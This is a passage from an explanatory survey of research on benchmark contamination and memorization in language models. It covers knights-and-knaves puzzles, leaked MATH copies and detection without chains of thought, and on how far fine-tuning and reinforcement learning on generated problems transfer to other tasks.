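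A low memorization score is a good sign only if accuracy is high, because a model that solves nothing also scores zero. A high score doesn't prove memorization. A model that has memorized nothing but gets each puzzle right half the time would solve about 50 of 100 puzzles and then fail about 25 of the variants of those 50, for a score of 0.25. Like the gap on the functional version of MATH, the score counts puzzles the model solved only before the change but not those it solved only afterward. The best evidence comes from comparing the puzzles a model trained on with new ones from the same generator. The fine-tuned models generally had higher memorization scores on their training puzzles than on the new ones.

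### Memorizing and learning at the same time

Without special training, most models did badly. Apart from OpenAI's o1, no model solved more than 70% of the two-person puzzles or 11% of the eight-person ones. Xie and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on puzzles of one size at a time, usually 1,000 of them. They trained the models either on questions and answers alone or with the worked solutions included.

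GPT-4o-mini came close to 100% accuracy on its training puzzles with three and five people. On eight-person training puzzles, memorization scores reached about 0.5, which means the models solved about half of all the puzzles in their original form but failed altered versions of them. Changing a puzzle's logic lowered accuracy more than changing its wording.

The models did worst when the roles were swapped, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama3-8B's memorization score rose to about 0.8. The researchers suspect that the models associate knights with honesty and disregard the new definition. The failure resembles GPT-4's trouble with base 9. It is weak evidence that the models had stored particular puzzles, because a model could learn a sound method from puzzles with honest knights and still fail every swapped puzzle by keeping the usual definition.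 For this reason, Xie and colleagues rely mainly on the other changes.

But the same training also made the models better at puzzles they had not seen, and training on puzzles of one size generally helped with other sizes. After fine-tuning on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini solved about 90% of new four- and five-person puzzles. Even when its training had included only the answers, it solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none before fine-tuning. Random guessing would solve one in 256. The researchers estimate that about 10^24 eight-person puzzles are possible, so the model can't have stored more than a tiny fraction of them.

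Memorization and skill can increase together. Suppose that early in training a model solves 40 of its 100 training puzzles, and still solves 20 of those after they are changed. Its memorization score is 0.20. Later it solves 95, and still solves 60 of those after a change, which gives the 0.35 from the earlier example. The number of puzzles it solves only in their original form has risen from 20 to 35, but the number it solves in both forms has tripled. Among the puzzles it solves, the share it fails after a change has fallen from 50% to 37%. Xie and colleagues found that as their models trained, the memorization score rose while this share fell.

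Some of Llama3-8B's improvement may have come from learning to give answers in a usable form. Before training, it solved almost none of the three-person puzzles, although guessing would solve one in eight, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. This could also help explain why Llama3-8B improved even after training on answers that were all wrong. The researchers made each wrong answer by reversing the roles of one or more randomly chosen people. They suggest that the model learned from the roles that remained correct, but in a five-person puzzle, an average of three roles were wrong. GPT-4o-mini, which was already better at following instructions, did not improve when every answer was wrong, though it did when no more than half were.

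But learning the answer format can't explain a score of 52% on new eight-person puzzles. The researchers also found evidence of learning inside Llama3-8B. They gave it puzzles, each followed by a true or false conclusion such as "Oliver is a knight", and fitted a simple classifier to its internal values. After the model was fine-tuned on answers alone, the classifier separated true from false conclusions almost perfectly in the middle layers. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy was usually below 90%. The researchers measured accuracy on the same examples they had used to fit the classifier, so the difference between the two results is more informative than the near-perfect score.

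*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) likewise starts from the observation that models readily memorize wrong training answers, often with little harm to their general reasoning. Memorizing some examples evidently doesn't stop a model from learning a method that works on others.

The new puzzles all came from the same generator, so the models may have learned a routine that works only for knights and knaves. Xie and colleagues ask whether shortcuts that solve only some of the puzzles might explain why accuracy stayed below 100%. *Logic-RL* (2025) later used the same puzzles and memorization score to compare fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

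### Copies of a test in the pretraining data

Developers are more likely to include test questions by accident during pretraining. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, reproduced this on a small scale. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems and their solutions. They kept the total amount of text the same for each model size, so adding more copies reduced the amount of web text.

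Including up to about 10 copies of the test questions in the training text made little difference to the scores. At around 100 copies the scores jumped, and with heavy contamination they came close to 100%. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies, even though 100 copies made up only about 2% of the largest model's training text, compared with about 20% of the smallest's.

The researchers then made one set of problems by rewording the originals and another by changing only the numbers. No model solved more than 0.04% of either set, or two problems in 5,000. The entire gain had come from memorized solutions.

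This result is much bleaker than the one for knights and knaves, but the models were also far weaker. They could solve almost no competition problems at the start and were probably too small to learn how from any amount of repetition. The MATH problems also need many different methods, whereas one method solves every knights-and-knaves puzzle. The experiment shows that memorization alone can produce a near-perfect score, but it doesn't show that a capable model would learn nothing from the same problems.

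A single copy had no clear effect on the models' scores, but it did change their probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct text a higher probability. From uncontaminated models, they estimated that the loss on the MATH solutions would never fall below 3.59, however much computation went into training. Almost all of the models trained with one copy had a lower loss than that. The limit is extrapolated from five small models and may be wrong, but the result suggests that probabilities can reveal contamination too slight to raise a score.

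Later training can weaken the effect. Training contaminated models for longer on fresh text raised their loss on the test problems, because the copies made up a smaller share of the training data. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems helped models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test, but increased the loss of those that had seen more. The more contaminated models apparently lost the memorized solutions faster than they learned new mathematics. A drop in score after further training can therefore mean a model has lost memorized answers rather than ability.

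The project also found a fault in a widely used scoring program, which gave MATH's own official solutions a score of only about 70%. The program's developers fixed the fault in August 2025, but MATH scores it produced before then may be too low.

### Why long solutions are harder to recite

To recite a solution, a model has to reproduce a long series of tokens without going off course. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the difficulty of each token with a formula:

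L(t) = E + A × t^(−α)

L(t) is the model's loss on token t when it is given all the correct earlier tokens. A is the part of the loss that shrinks as the solution continues, α controls how fast it shrinks, and E is the part that stays constant. The sum of the losses determines the chance of reciting the whole solution.

If E is above zero, every token carries some risk, and the chance of success falls exponentially with length. With E at 0.01 and the other term ignored, a model would complete 37% of 100-token solutions but 2% of 400-token ones. With enough copies, E is close to zero. If α is 1 or less, the chance of success then still shrinks towards zero, but more slowly. If α is above 1, the model's predictions become more certain so quickly that the chance of success levels off as solutions get longer.

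Temperature also affects accuracy. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, and heavily contaminated models recited long solutions almost as well as short ones. Higher temperatures make less likely tokens more common. For the largest model trained on 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on those of 400 tokens.

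The researchers suggest raising the sampling temperature to expose memorization. At a temperature of 1, scores fell by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models, but only by a factor of about two in the others. But the less contaminated models had almost no correct answers to begin with. To show that the method can distinguish memory from skill, someone would have to test it on models that can solve the problems without having memorized them.

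### Leaks during fine-tuning

Even smaller amounts of test questions can have a large effect on scores when they are included in fine-tuning. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of each of six complete tests. The clean version averaged 42.5% on those tests, and the contaminated version averaged 53.3%. On the 2025 AIME, the contaminated version scored 40.0%, compared with 21.7% for the clean one, but both scored 77.5% on AMC23, another set of American competition problems.

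A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%, so this training raised the average score more than contamination did. The contaminated version still scored higher on two of the six tests.

Chen and colleagues found much larger effects using their programming test, which gives old problems new stories. They fine-tuned small models on some or all of the problems in a published test, then compared scores on the published problems and the rewritten ones. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in at least one of three attempts. For the rewritten problems, each attempt used a different story.

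| Model | Published problems | Rewritten problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22 | 17 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, after the leak | 82 | 13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35 | 31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, after the leak | 88 | 24 |

The leak raised the smaller model's score by 60 points and the larger one's by 53, but both got slightly worse at the rewritten problems. The same program would have solved both versions of each problem, so the models seem to have linked each stored program to a particular description without learning what kind of problem it solves.

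Even when no test questions had been deliberately leaked to them, the models scored 4 or 5 points lower on the rewritten problems than on the published ones. They may have already seen the published problems, but the new stories could also be harder to follow. Chen and colleagues say that some of the stories contain confusing extra information, and a manual check found that about 5% did not match the original problem.

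The researchers also looked for released models that did unusually well on the published problems compared with the rewritten ones. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did so on both MBPP and HumanEval, a similar set of exercises, and they consider this a possible sign of contamination.

These planted leaks are larger and more concentrated than most accidental ones. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) puts the usual reported inflation at between a few points and 20. As the title indicates, this seldom changes which model comes out ahead. That is plausible if competing models have had similar exposure to the test, but their individual scores would still be too high.

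### Asking for the answer without the working

Memorized answers may not affect a capable model's score, because the model can solve the questions anyway. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, therefore test models without a chain of thought. With open models, they begin the reply with "The final answer is", so the model has to answer immediately. They tell commercial models to give only the answer.

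Some models can do a fair amount of arithmetic without written steps, so the researchers compare each original question with a reworded version that has new numbers of about the same size. In one original question, Jack's six books make a stack 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, so each book has 160 pages on average. In the reworded version, five notebooks make a stack 15 inches thick, with 90 pages to the inch, and the average is 270. If a model does much better on the original questions, it has probably memorized the answers.

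The first model tested was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose developers say it trained on the GSM8K training questions. With a chain of thought, it solved 95.8% of those questions and 96.2% of the new versions, so there was no sign of memorization. Without a chain of thought, it solved 42.3% when only the wording had changed and 33.2% when the numbers had changed too. The model had retained a link between a question's content and its answer that did not depend on the exact wording.

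Two checks make it unlikely that the drop came mainly from the new versions being slightly harder. Human raters judged the two versions equally difficult in 93 of 100 GSM8K pairs. The researchers also made new versions of questions from GSM1k, which appeared after the model's training, and the model scored about the same on both versions (23.3% and 22.2%).

The method also detected contamination that the researchers had planted. They fine-tuned the Qwen model on six paraphrases of each problem in one half of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The model then solved, without writing out its steps, about 27% of a sample of the originals and 17% of the versions with new numbers. The researchers found little or no evidence of contamination for the other half.

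### Remembered answers in released models

Lan and colleagues then tested released models on the GSM8K test questions and MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. They convert the p-value of each gap into what they call contamination confidence, which runs from 0.5 for no evidence to 1. For p-values below about 0.37, the formula is

B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p), confidence = B / (B + 1)

B is the largest factor by which the result could favor contamination over chance. The confidence is therefore an upper limit on the probability of contamination, assuming a prior probability of 50%. A p-value of 0.05 gives a confidence of 0.71 and a p-value of 0.01 gives 0.89, so a confidence around 0.7 is weak evidence.

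The table gives percent accuracy without a chain of thought on the original questions and the new versions, followed by the confidence.

| Model | GSM8K, original / new | Confidence | MATH-500, original / new | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 29.7 / 28.1 | 0.62 | 34.0 / 32.4 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 | 27.8 / 27.1 | 0.50 | 29.4 / 26.0 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 55.7 / 53.0 | 0.86 | 38.0 / 32.9 | 0.98 |
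| GPT-5.1 | 54.9 / 53.7 | 0.55 | 39.6 / 37.6 | 0.55 |

For the Qwen models, the researchers could also measure the probability of the correct answer, which is more sensitive than counting correct replies. By this measure, confidence was above 0.99 for Qwen2.5-Math on both tests and for Qwen3 on MATH-500, but Qwen3 showed almost no sign of having memorized GSM8K.

GPT-4o's result on MATH-500 is fairly strong evidence that it had stored some answers, while its result on GSM8K is weaker evidence. But the gaps of 5.1 and 2.7 points don't measure how much contamination raised its ordinary scores. GPT-4o lost almost nothing on GSM-Symbolic or GSM1k when it could write out its steps, so any stored GSM8K answers probably added little to its ordinary score. The result without written steps also fits the large gaps on the functional version of MATH, where the models didn't write out their steps either.

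GPT-5.1's gaps were too small to distinguish from chance. Its two-point gap on MATH-500 amounts to ten problems, so the test could have missed a small amount of memorization. Lan and colleagues say they don't know why the model differs from GPT-4o, and they draw no conclusion about GPT-5.1's training data. They also warn that telling commercial models to skip the working may become less effective as developers train them more heavily to reason step by step.

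## Training on related problems and testing on different ones

Developers can raise a model's score without leaked test questions by training it on new problems of the kind it gets wrong, such as longer word problems or logic puzzles. Near transfer is improvement on problems similar to the training problems, such as slightly larger puzzles from the same generator, while far transfer is improvement on a different kind of problem, such as competition mathematics after training on puzzles.

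Most of the experiments below found some near transfer. Results for far transfer ranged from no gain to large gains, though some of the largest gains may come partly from models learning to present their answers properly.

### Three fine-tuning experiments

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-13B-chat, a 2023 model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, on problems from DyVal, which turns random trees and networks into questions. They made 2,000 examples of each of the five tree tasks, using trees with three levels, and added examples of the two network tasks, using networks with 7 or 10 nodes. Each example included a full worked solution, which for network questions showed every step of the search, including dead ends. They then tested the model on trees with four levels and networks with 15 or 20 nodes.

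The fine-tuned model did better on all seven tasks. The gains were clearest in true-or-false logic, deductive logic and reaching a node, while arithmetic, linear equations, abductive logic and the highest-value path remained difficult. The paper gives these results only as a chart. It calls one test set in-distribution and another out-of-distribution but lists the same settings for both, including four-level trees. Even the in-distribution problems were therefore probably larger than those in training.

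Part of the improvement may come from the answer format. The untrained model scored zero at reaching a node in this experiment, but about 39% on networks of the same size in the paper's main results. The zero probably means that the model was not giving usable answers, as with the four models that scored zero in the main tests.

The model also improved on six existing tests, two each for arithmetic, logic and algorithms. These tests are more like the training problems than they look. Zhu and colleagues point out that a GSM8K question can be drawn as a tree with two or three levels. They were more surprised by the gains on the algorithm tests, which require dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. No training task was labeled as dynamic programming, but one was to find the highest-value path through a one-way network, which is a textbook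 use of it.

In a smaller experiment, researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 abductive logic problems and 100 node-reaching problems from the three easier levels, then tested it on the hardest level. Its accuracy rose from 55.3% to 85.1% on the logic problems and from 50.0% to 96.5% on the node-reaching problems. The effects on general language tests were mixed. Its score rose from 73.0% to 77.5% on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but fell from 59.2% to 45.1% on WNLI, a test of what pronouns refer to. WNLI has only 71 questions, so the drop amounts to ten more errors.

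Mirzadeh and colleagues got a less encouraging result with their altered GSM8K questions. They fine-tuned Microsoft's Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one extra clause (P1), generated from 50 templates that were not in the test. Its score rose slightly on P1 but fell on P2, which has two extra clauses. They conclude that more training data is unlikely to improve language models' reasoning.

That is a broad conclusion to draw from one small model. The slight gain on P1 also weakens it. If 10,000 examples barely helped the model with new P1 questions, it had learned little that could carry over to P2, so the experiment is better evidence about this particular training than about transfer.

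Lin and colleagues tested transfer with KUMO, their game in which players eliminate possible explanations. They split the medical setting into two halves with no diseases or diagnostic tests in common. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on about 100,000 games from one half, using either easy games with 4 possible diseases or hard games with 12. A figure caption lists the models' sizes as 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, but the methods section lists them as 3 and 14 billion.

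Both models did best on the half they had trained on and fairly well on the other half. They did poorly in the other four settings, and in the fantasy setting their scores were close to random guessing. Training on hard games helped with easy ones, but not the reverse. Lin and colleagues welcomed this result because they wanted to know whether a developer could inflate a KUMO score by practicing on published games.

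### Why the three results differ

The degree of difference between the training and test problems can't explain these results by itself. P2 questions are only one clause longer than P1 questions, yet Phi-3.5 got worse at them, while Llama2 improved on published tests with quite different wording. In KUMO, the rules of the game are the same in every setting, so a model that had learned to play from the guidebook alone should have managed the fantasy games too.

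The variety of the training data probably matters more. The DyVal data mixed seven tasks and several sizes of tree and network. The 10,000 P1 questions came from 50 templates, so each solution appeared 200 times on average, with different details. The KUMO models trained on only half of one setting, and they went through their training games 100 times, compared with three for Llama2. With data that narrow, a model can do well in training by relying on features that all the examples share, such as medical terms.

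The training examples also differed in how much reasoning they showed. Llama2 learned from full solutions, while the KUMO models learned to produce only the best next move, without written reasoning. To choose well among 16 diagnostic tests, a player has to compare what each possible result would rule out, which is a lot of computation to do without writing anything down. The lack of written reasoning may also be why the models trained on easy games failed on the hard ones.

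The models also differed in ability before training. Llama2-13B-chat could solve almost none of the arithmetic problems with four-level trees, so it had a lot to gain from examples of the method and the answer format. Phi-3.5 already solved most P1 questions, and training on thousands of similar solutions may have disrupted its existing skills. None of the experiments changed these factors one at a time, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

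Results from models this small also can't show what would happen with large ones. A small model may have to learn a method from the training examples, whereas a stronger model may already have most of the skill and need only a little help to apply it. GPT-3.5's large gains from 100 examples per task fit this explanation, as does GPT-4's improvement in base 9 with 16 worked examples in the prompt and no training. Small models may also gain many points just by learning the answer format, as Llama3-8B perhaps did on knights and knaves puzzles.

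### Rewarding correct answers

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a model learns from its own attempts instead of imitating written solutions. In one common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above their average more likely and the others less likely.

Generated problems suit this method because a generator can supply endless new questions and check every answer. But the model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts get the same score, so it has to solve a problem at least occasionally before it can improve.

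*Logic-RL* (2025) applied a similar method to the knights-and-knaves puzzles. The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people. Each reply gained 1 point if its format was right and lost 1 point if it was wrong. It then gained 2 points if the answer was fully correct, lost 1.5 if the answer was wrong, and lost 2 if the answer was missing or unreadable. In early runs, the model sometimes skipped the reasoning or guessed repeatedly, so the researchers tightened the format rules.

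The table shows accuracy in percent by the number of people in the puzzle. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high setting, is included for comparison.

| Model | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 49 | 40 | 25 | 11 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 99 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 91 | 80 | 67 |
| o3-mini | 99 | 98 | 97 | 95 | 94 | 89 | 83 |

The model's score on eight-person puzzles rose from 1% to 67%, even though its training included no puzzles of that size. This is strong near transfer to larger puzzles. (The paper's table gives the gain as 48 points, but the two scores differ by 66.) OpenAI's o1 solved only 20% of the eight-person puzzles.

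The transfer to very different problems is more surprising. After training only on these puzzles, the model improved by 125% on AIME problems from 2021 to 2024 and by 38% on problems from the AMC, an easier American math competition. Both figures are relative, so a 125% improvement could mean a rise from 4% to 9% or from 20% to 45%. It doesn't by itself show that the model became good at competition mathematics.

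The researchers think the model learned general habits such as checking its work and trying alternatives. Its replies grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens during the first 1,000 training steps, and words such as "verify" became more common. But the model was already checking its work and trying alternatives by step 10, so training probably strengthened habits it had picked up earlier. Longer replies alone did not ensure improvement. In a separate comparison, one model improved while its replies became slightly shorter, and another wrote increasingly long replies without improving.

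Memorization could also have contributed to the result. The competition problems were public before the model came out, and Lan and colleagues found strong signs of memorized answers in Qwen2.5-Math, a related model. If the puzzle training made the model better at setting out a solution, it may also have helped it use solutions it had memorized. Problems published after the model's release would have been a cleaner test.

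### Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers

*Logic-RL* also compared reinforcement learning with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a simpler way of training a model on its own solutions. The original model attempted each puzzle many times, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the shortest correct reply to each.

The researchers compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by plotting accuracy on new puzzles against a memorization score, the share of training puzzles that a model solves only in their original form. With fine-tuning, accuracy on new puzzles rose slightly while the memorization score rose quickly. With reinforcement learning, accuracy rose much further, and the memorization score rose little or fell. They concluded that models memorize with fine-tuning and generalize with reinforcement learning.

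The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning is the better of these two methods, but the slogan overstates the result. The original model solved only 2% of seven-person puzzles, so it could supply few correct solutions to the hardest problems. Some of its correct replies to small puzzles must have been lucky guesses, since a three-person puzzle has only eight possible answers. Choosing the shortest reply would tend to favor guesses and discard replies that checked their work carefully. During reinforcement learning, the model kept producing new solutions as it improved, and could make them as long as necessary.

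Better training examples might therefore have narrowed the difference, since GPT-4o-mini learned to solve about half of new eight-person puzzles when Xie and colleagues fine-tuned it on answers alone.

### Training against the GSM-Symbolic drop

One remedy for models that lose points when the numbers in a question change is to train them to solve the question without its numbers. Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AbstRaL* with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their system first replaces the numbers with symbols, so in the question about Natalia's clips, April's sales of 48 become in0. The model then writes a general solution, with out0 = in0/2 for May and out1 = in0 + out0 for the total. An equation solver substitutes 48 for in0 and gets a total of 72.

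The training had two stages. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on GSM8K training questions that a larger model had rewritten in this form. Then they used reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct final answer and another for a formula close to the reference solution:

reward = r × (1 − edits / length)

Here r is the largest possible reward, edits is the number of symbols someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's formula into the reference, and length is the number of symbols in the longer formula. If the model writes out1 = in0 − out0, one of the five symbols is wrong, so the model gets 80% of the reward, whereas it would get nothing under an answer-only reward.

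The table compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the original GSM8K training questions. The first two score columns come from the GSM-Symbolic templates, and the last two come from GSM-Plus, which has several altered versions of every GSM8K test question. Scores are percent accuracy.

| Model and training | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Full GSM8K test | With irrelevant detail |
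|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, no extra training | 38.0 | 34.0 | 42.4 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, ordinary RL | 35.0 | 32.3 | 38.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AbstRaL | 44.0 | 44.6 | 46.7 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, no extra training | 95.0 | 87.7 | 91.8 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary RL | 96.0 | 88.1 | 93.4 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AbstRaL | 91.0 | 90.2 | 89.2 | 82.3 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap between the original and altered questions shrank from 7.3 points to 0.8, mostly because its score on the originals fell by 4 points. Its score on the altered questions rose by only 2.5. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may have stopped relying on familiar numbers from contaminated training data. That is possible, but with 100 questions, a 4-point loss is only four questions.

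GSM-Plus provides better evidence because it has 1,319 questions in each version. On three versions with altered numbers, the same model's average rose from 84.1% to 89.1%, almost equal to its 89.2% on the originals. The gap narrowed mostly because the model solved more of the altered questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the average only to 86.0% and left a gap of more than 7 points, so practice on the original kind of question was not enough to close it.

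At test time, the system also used a 70-billion-parameter model to pick out the numbers and a program to do the calculations. These tools don't explain the result, because the small model scored 90.0% on the questions with new names and numbers when it did everything itself, compared with 90.2% with the tools.

After fine-tuning alone, the model scored 82.0% on the original questions and 78.5% on the altered ones, worse than with no extra training. Adding reinforcement learning with a reward only for the answer raised these scores to 87.0% and 83.2%, and a reward for nearly correct formulas produced the rest of the improvement. The full method also has the model list smaller questions first and quote the facts it needs for each one. Without this, the score on questions with irrelevant details fell from 82.3% to 66.8%, while other scores changed little.

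The larger model's gains on tests unlike its training problems were mostly small. Its score rose from 83.5% to 83.9% on MATH and from 13.3% to 16.7% on the 2024 AIME, which is one more problem out of 30. But on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, it rose from 43.7% to 54.8%, compared with 46.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The smallest model gained almost 5 points on MATH. Learning to separate a method from its numbers may help with other problems, but these results don't show why the larger model improved so much more on BIG-Bench Hard than on the other tests.

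### From one kind of problem to another

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) released REASONING GYM, a set of more than 100 problem generators covering mathematics, logic, algorithms and games. Their experiments are the most direct comparison of near and far transfer. They mainly trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, using GRPO.

For near transfer, the researchers trained the model on several tasks in a category and tested it on another task from the same category. Its accuracy rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra, from 52.3% to 59.7% in algorithms and from 89.7% to 96.0% in arithmetic. It rose only from 40.3% to 42.3% in "cognition", which includes pattern tasks, and from 0% to 3.3% in games. Each test had only 50 problems, which they ran three times, so the smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

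For far transfer, they trained on one category and tested on others. The table gives some of the results in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 |
| Algebra | Arithmetic | 29.6 | 46.1 |
| Logic | Cognition | 11.6 | 24.9 |
| Logic | Games | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Games | Grid puzzles | 6.5 | 4.3 |

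Stojanovski and colleagues take the large gains as strong evidence that the model learned general reasoning skills. Far transfer is often larger than near transfer, the opposite of what one would expect if the model were mainly learning skills for particular kinds of problems. The difference is partly due to the two experiments using different tests. The untrained model scored 89.7% in arithmetic in the first and 29.6% in the second.

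Learning the answer format could also explain part of the far transfer. The training reward included up to 0.2 points for the right format on top of 1 point for a correct answer, and the researchers say that some of the early improvement came from the format reward. The scores in the table don't include format points, but a correct answer that the scoring program can't read may still count as wrong. The untrained model's score of 0.8% in geometry looks suspiciously low for a model that could solve almost half of the MATH problems. Rescoring its replies by hand would show how many correct answers the program had marked wrong.

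The researchers trained two models on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry, then checked them on published tests from outside the collection. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, a gain far too large to be chance. Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model of about the same size, rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%. On GSM8K, both gained half a point, less than the margin of error.

The difference between the two models makes it hard to generalize about the training. Qwen2.5 may have seen more mathematics in pretraining, so reinforcement learning could bring out skills that Llama lacked. It may also have memorized some MATH solutions. Prompt format could also explain the difference, because the MATH prompts contained no worked examples while the GSM8K prompts contained eight. A gain in one model family needs testing in others before anyone credits it to the training problems.

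Researchers have since built larger collections. *TRON* (2026) has 520 generated environments for models that work with images. Each one supplies new problems during training and adjusts its difficulty separately. *Reasoning Core* (2026) also uses a wide mix of generated tasks, but it trains models on completed solutions instead of rewarding their own attempts. It compares the effects of individual generators under matched training conditions, which the three early fine-tuning experiments lacked.

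The same collections can make dynamic benchmarks less useful as tests of unfamiliar problems. If a developer trains a model on problems from a public generator, every new problem from that generator comes from the same distribution as the training problems. Lin and colleagues plan to add new settings to KUMO every two months, but the rules of the game will stay the same.

### Harder versions, combined skills and new methods

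A test problem can differ from the training problems in several ways, and the type of difference seems to matter as much as its size. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built separate training and test sets for three types of difference. They used 40 problem generators in areas such as algebra, geometry and counting, with problems at about AIME level. They trained Qwen models on the training sets.

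The first type is a harder version of the same problem. The model might train on counting the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon, then be tested on a 12-sided figure. The researchers chose training problems that the untrained model solved less than half the time, to leave room for improvement.

The second combines two skills that the model has practiced separately. In one example, the model learns to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers in some problems and the roots of a polynomial in others. In the test, it must find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The first polynomial factors into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and the second into (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

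The third requires a different method. In training, the model counts the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do by working through the cases. The test problem is to count the n-letter words that can be made from n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Working through cases quickly becomes unmanageable. But with unlimited copies there would be 3ⁿ words, and only the three words made of a single repeated letter need more than n − 1 copies, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

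Training clearly helped models solve harder versions of the training problems, though the gains leveled off as the problems became more complex. It helped much less with problems that required combining skills and hardly at all with those that required new methods. This pattern suggests that the models had mostly learned to apply a particular method more reliably.

The weakest result may be due to how reinforcement learning works, since training can make a method more common only if the model sometimes tries it. If working through cases earns the reward on every training problem, training doesn't encourage the model to look for the subtraction method and may even make the model less likely to try it. A training set in which the familiar method often fails would be a fairer test of whether a model can learn to look for another.

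Sun and colleagues expect that targeted training data could fix many of the individual failures but might hide a deeper weakness. Their experiments don't show that large models have the same weakness. OpenAI's results on open mathematics problems in 2026 suggest that a much stronger model can at least combine known methods in new ways. These studies don't test how training on a single type of problem affects a model that capable.
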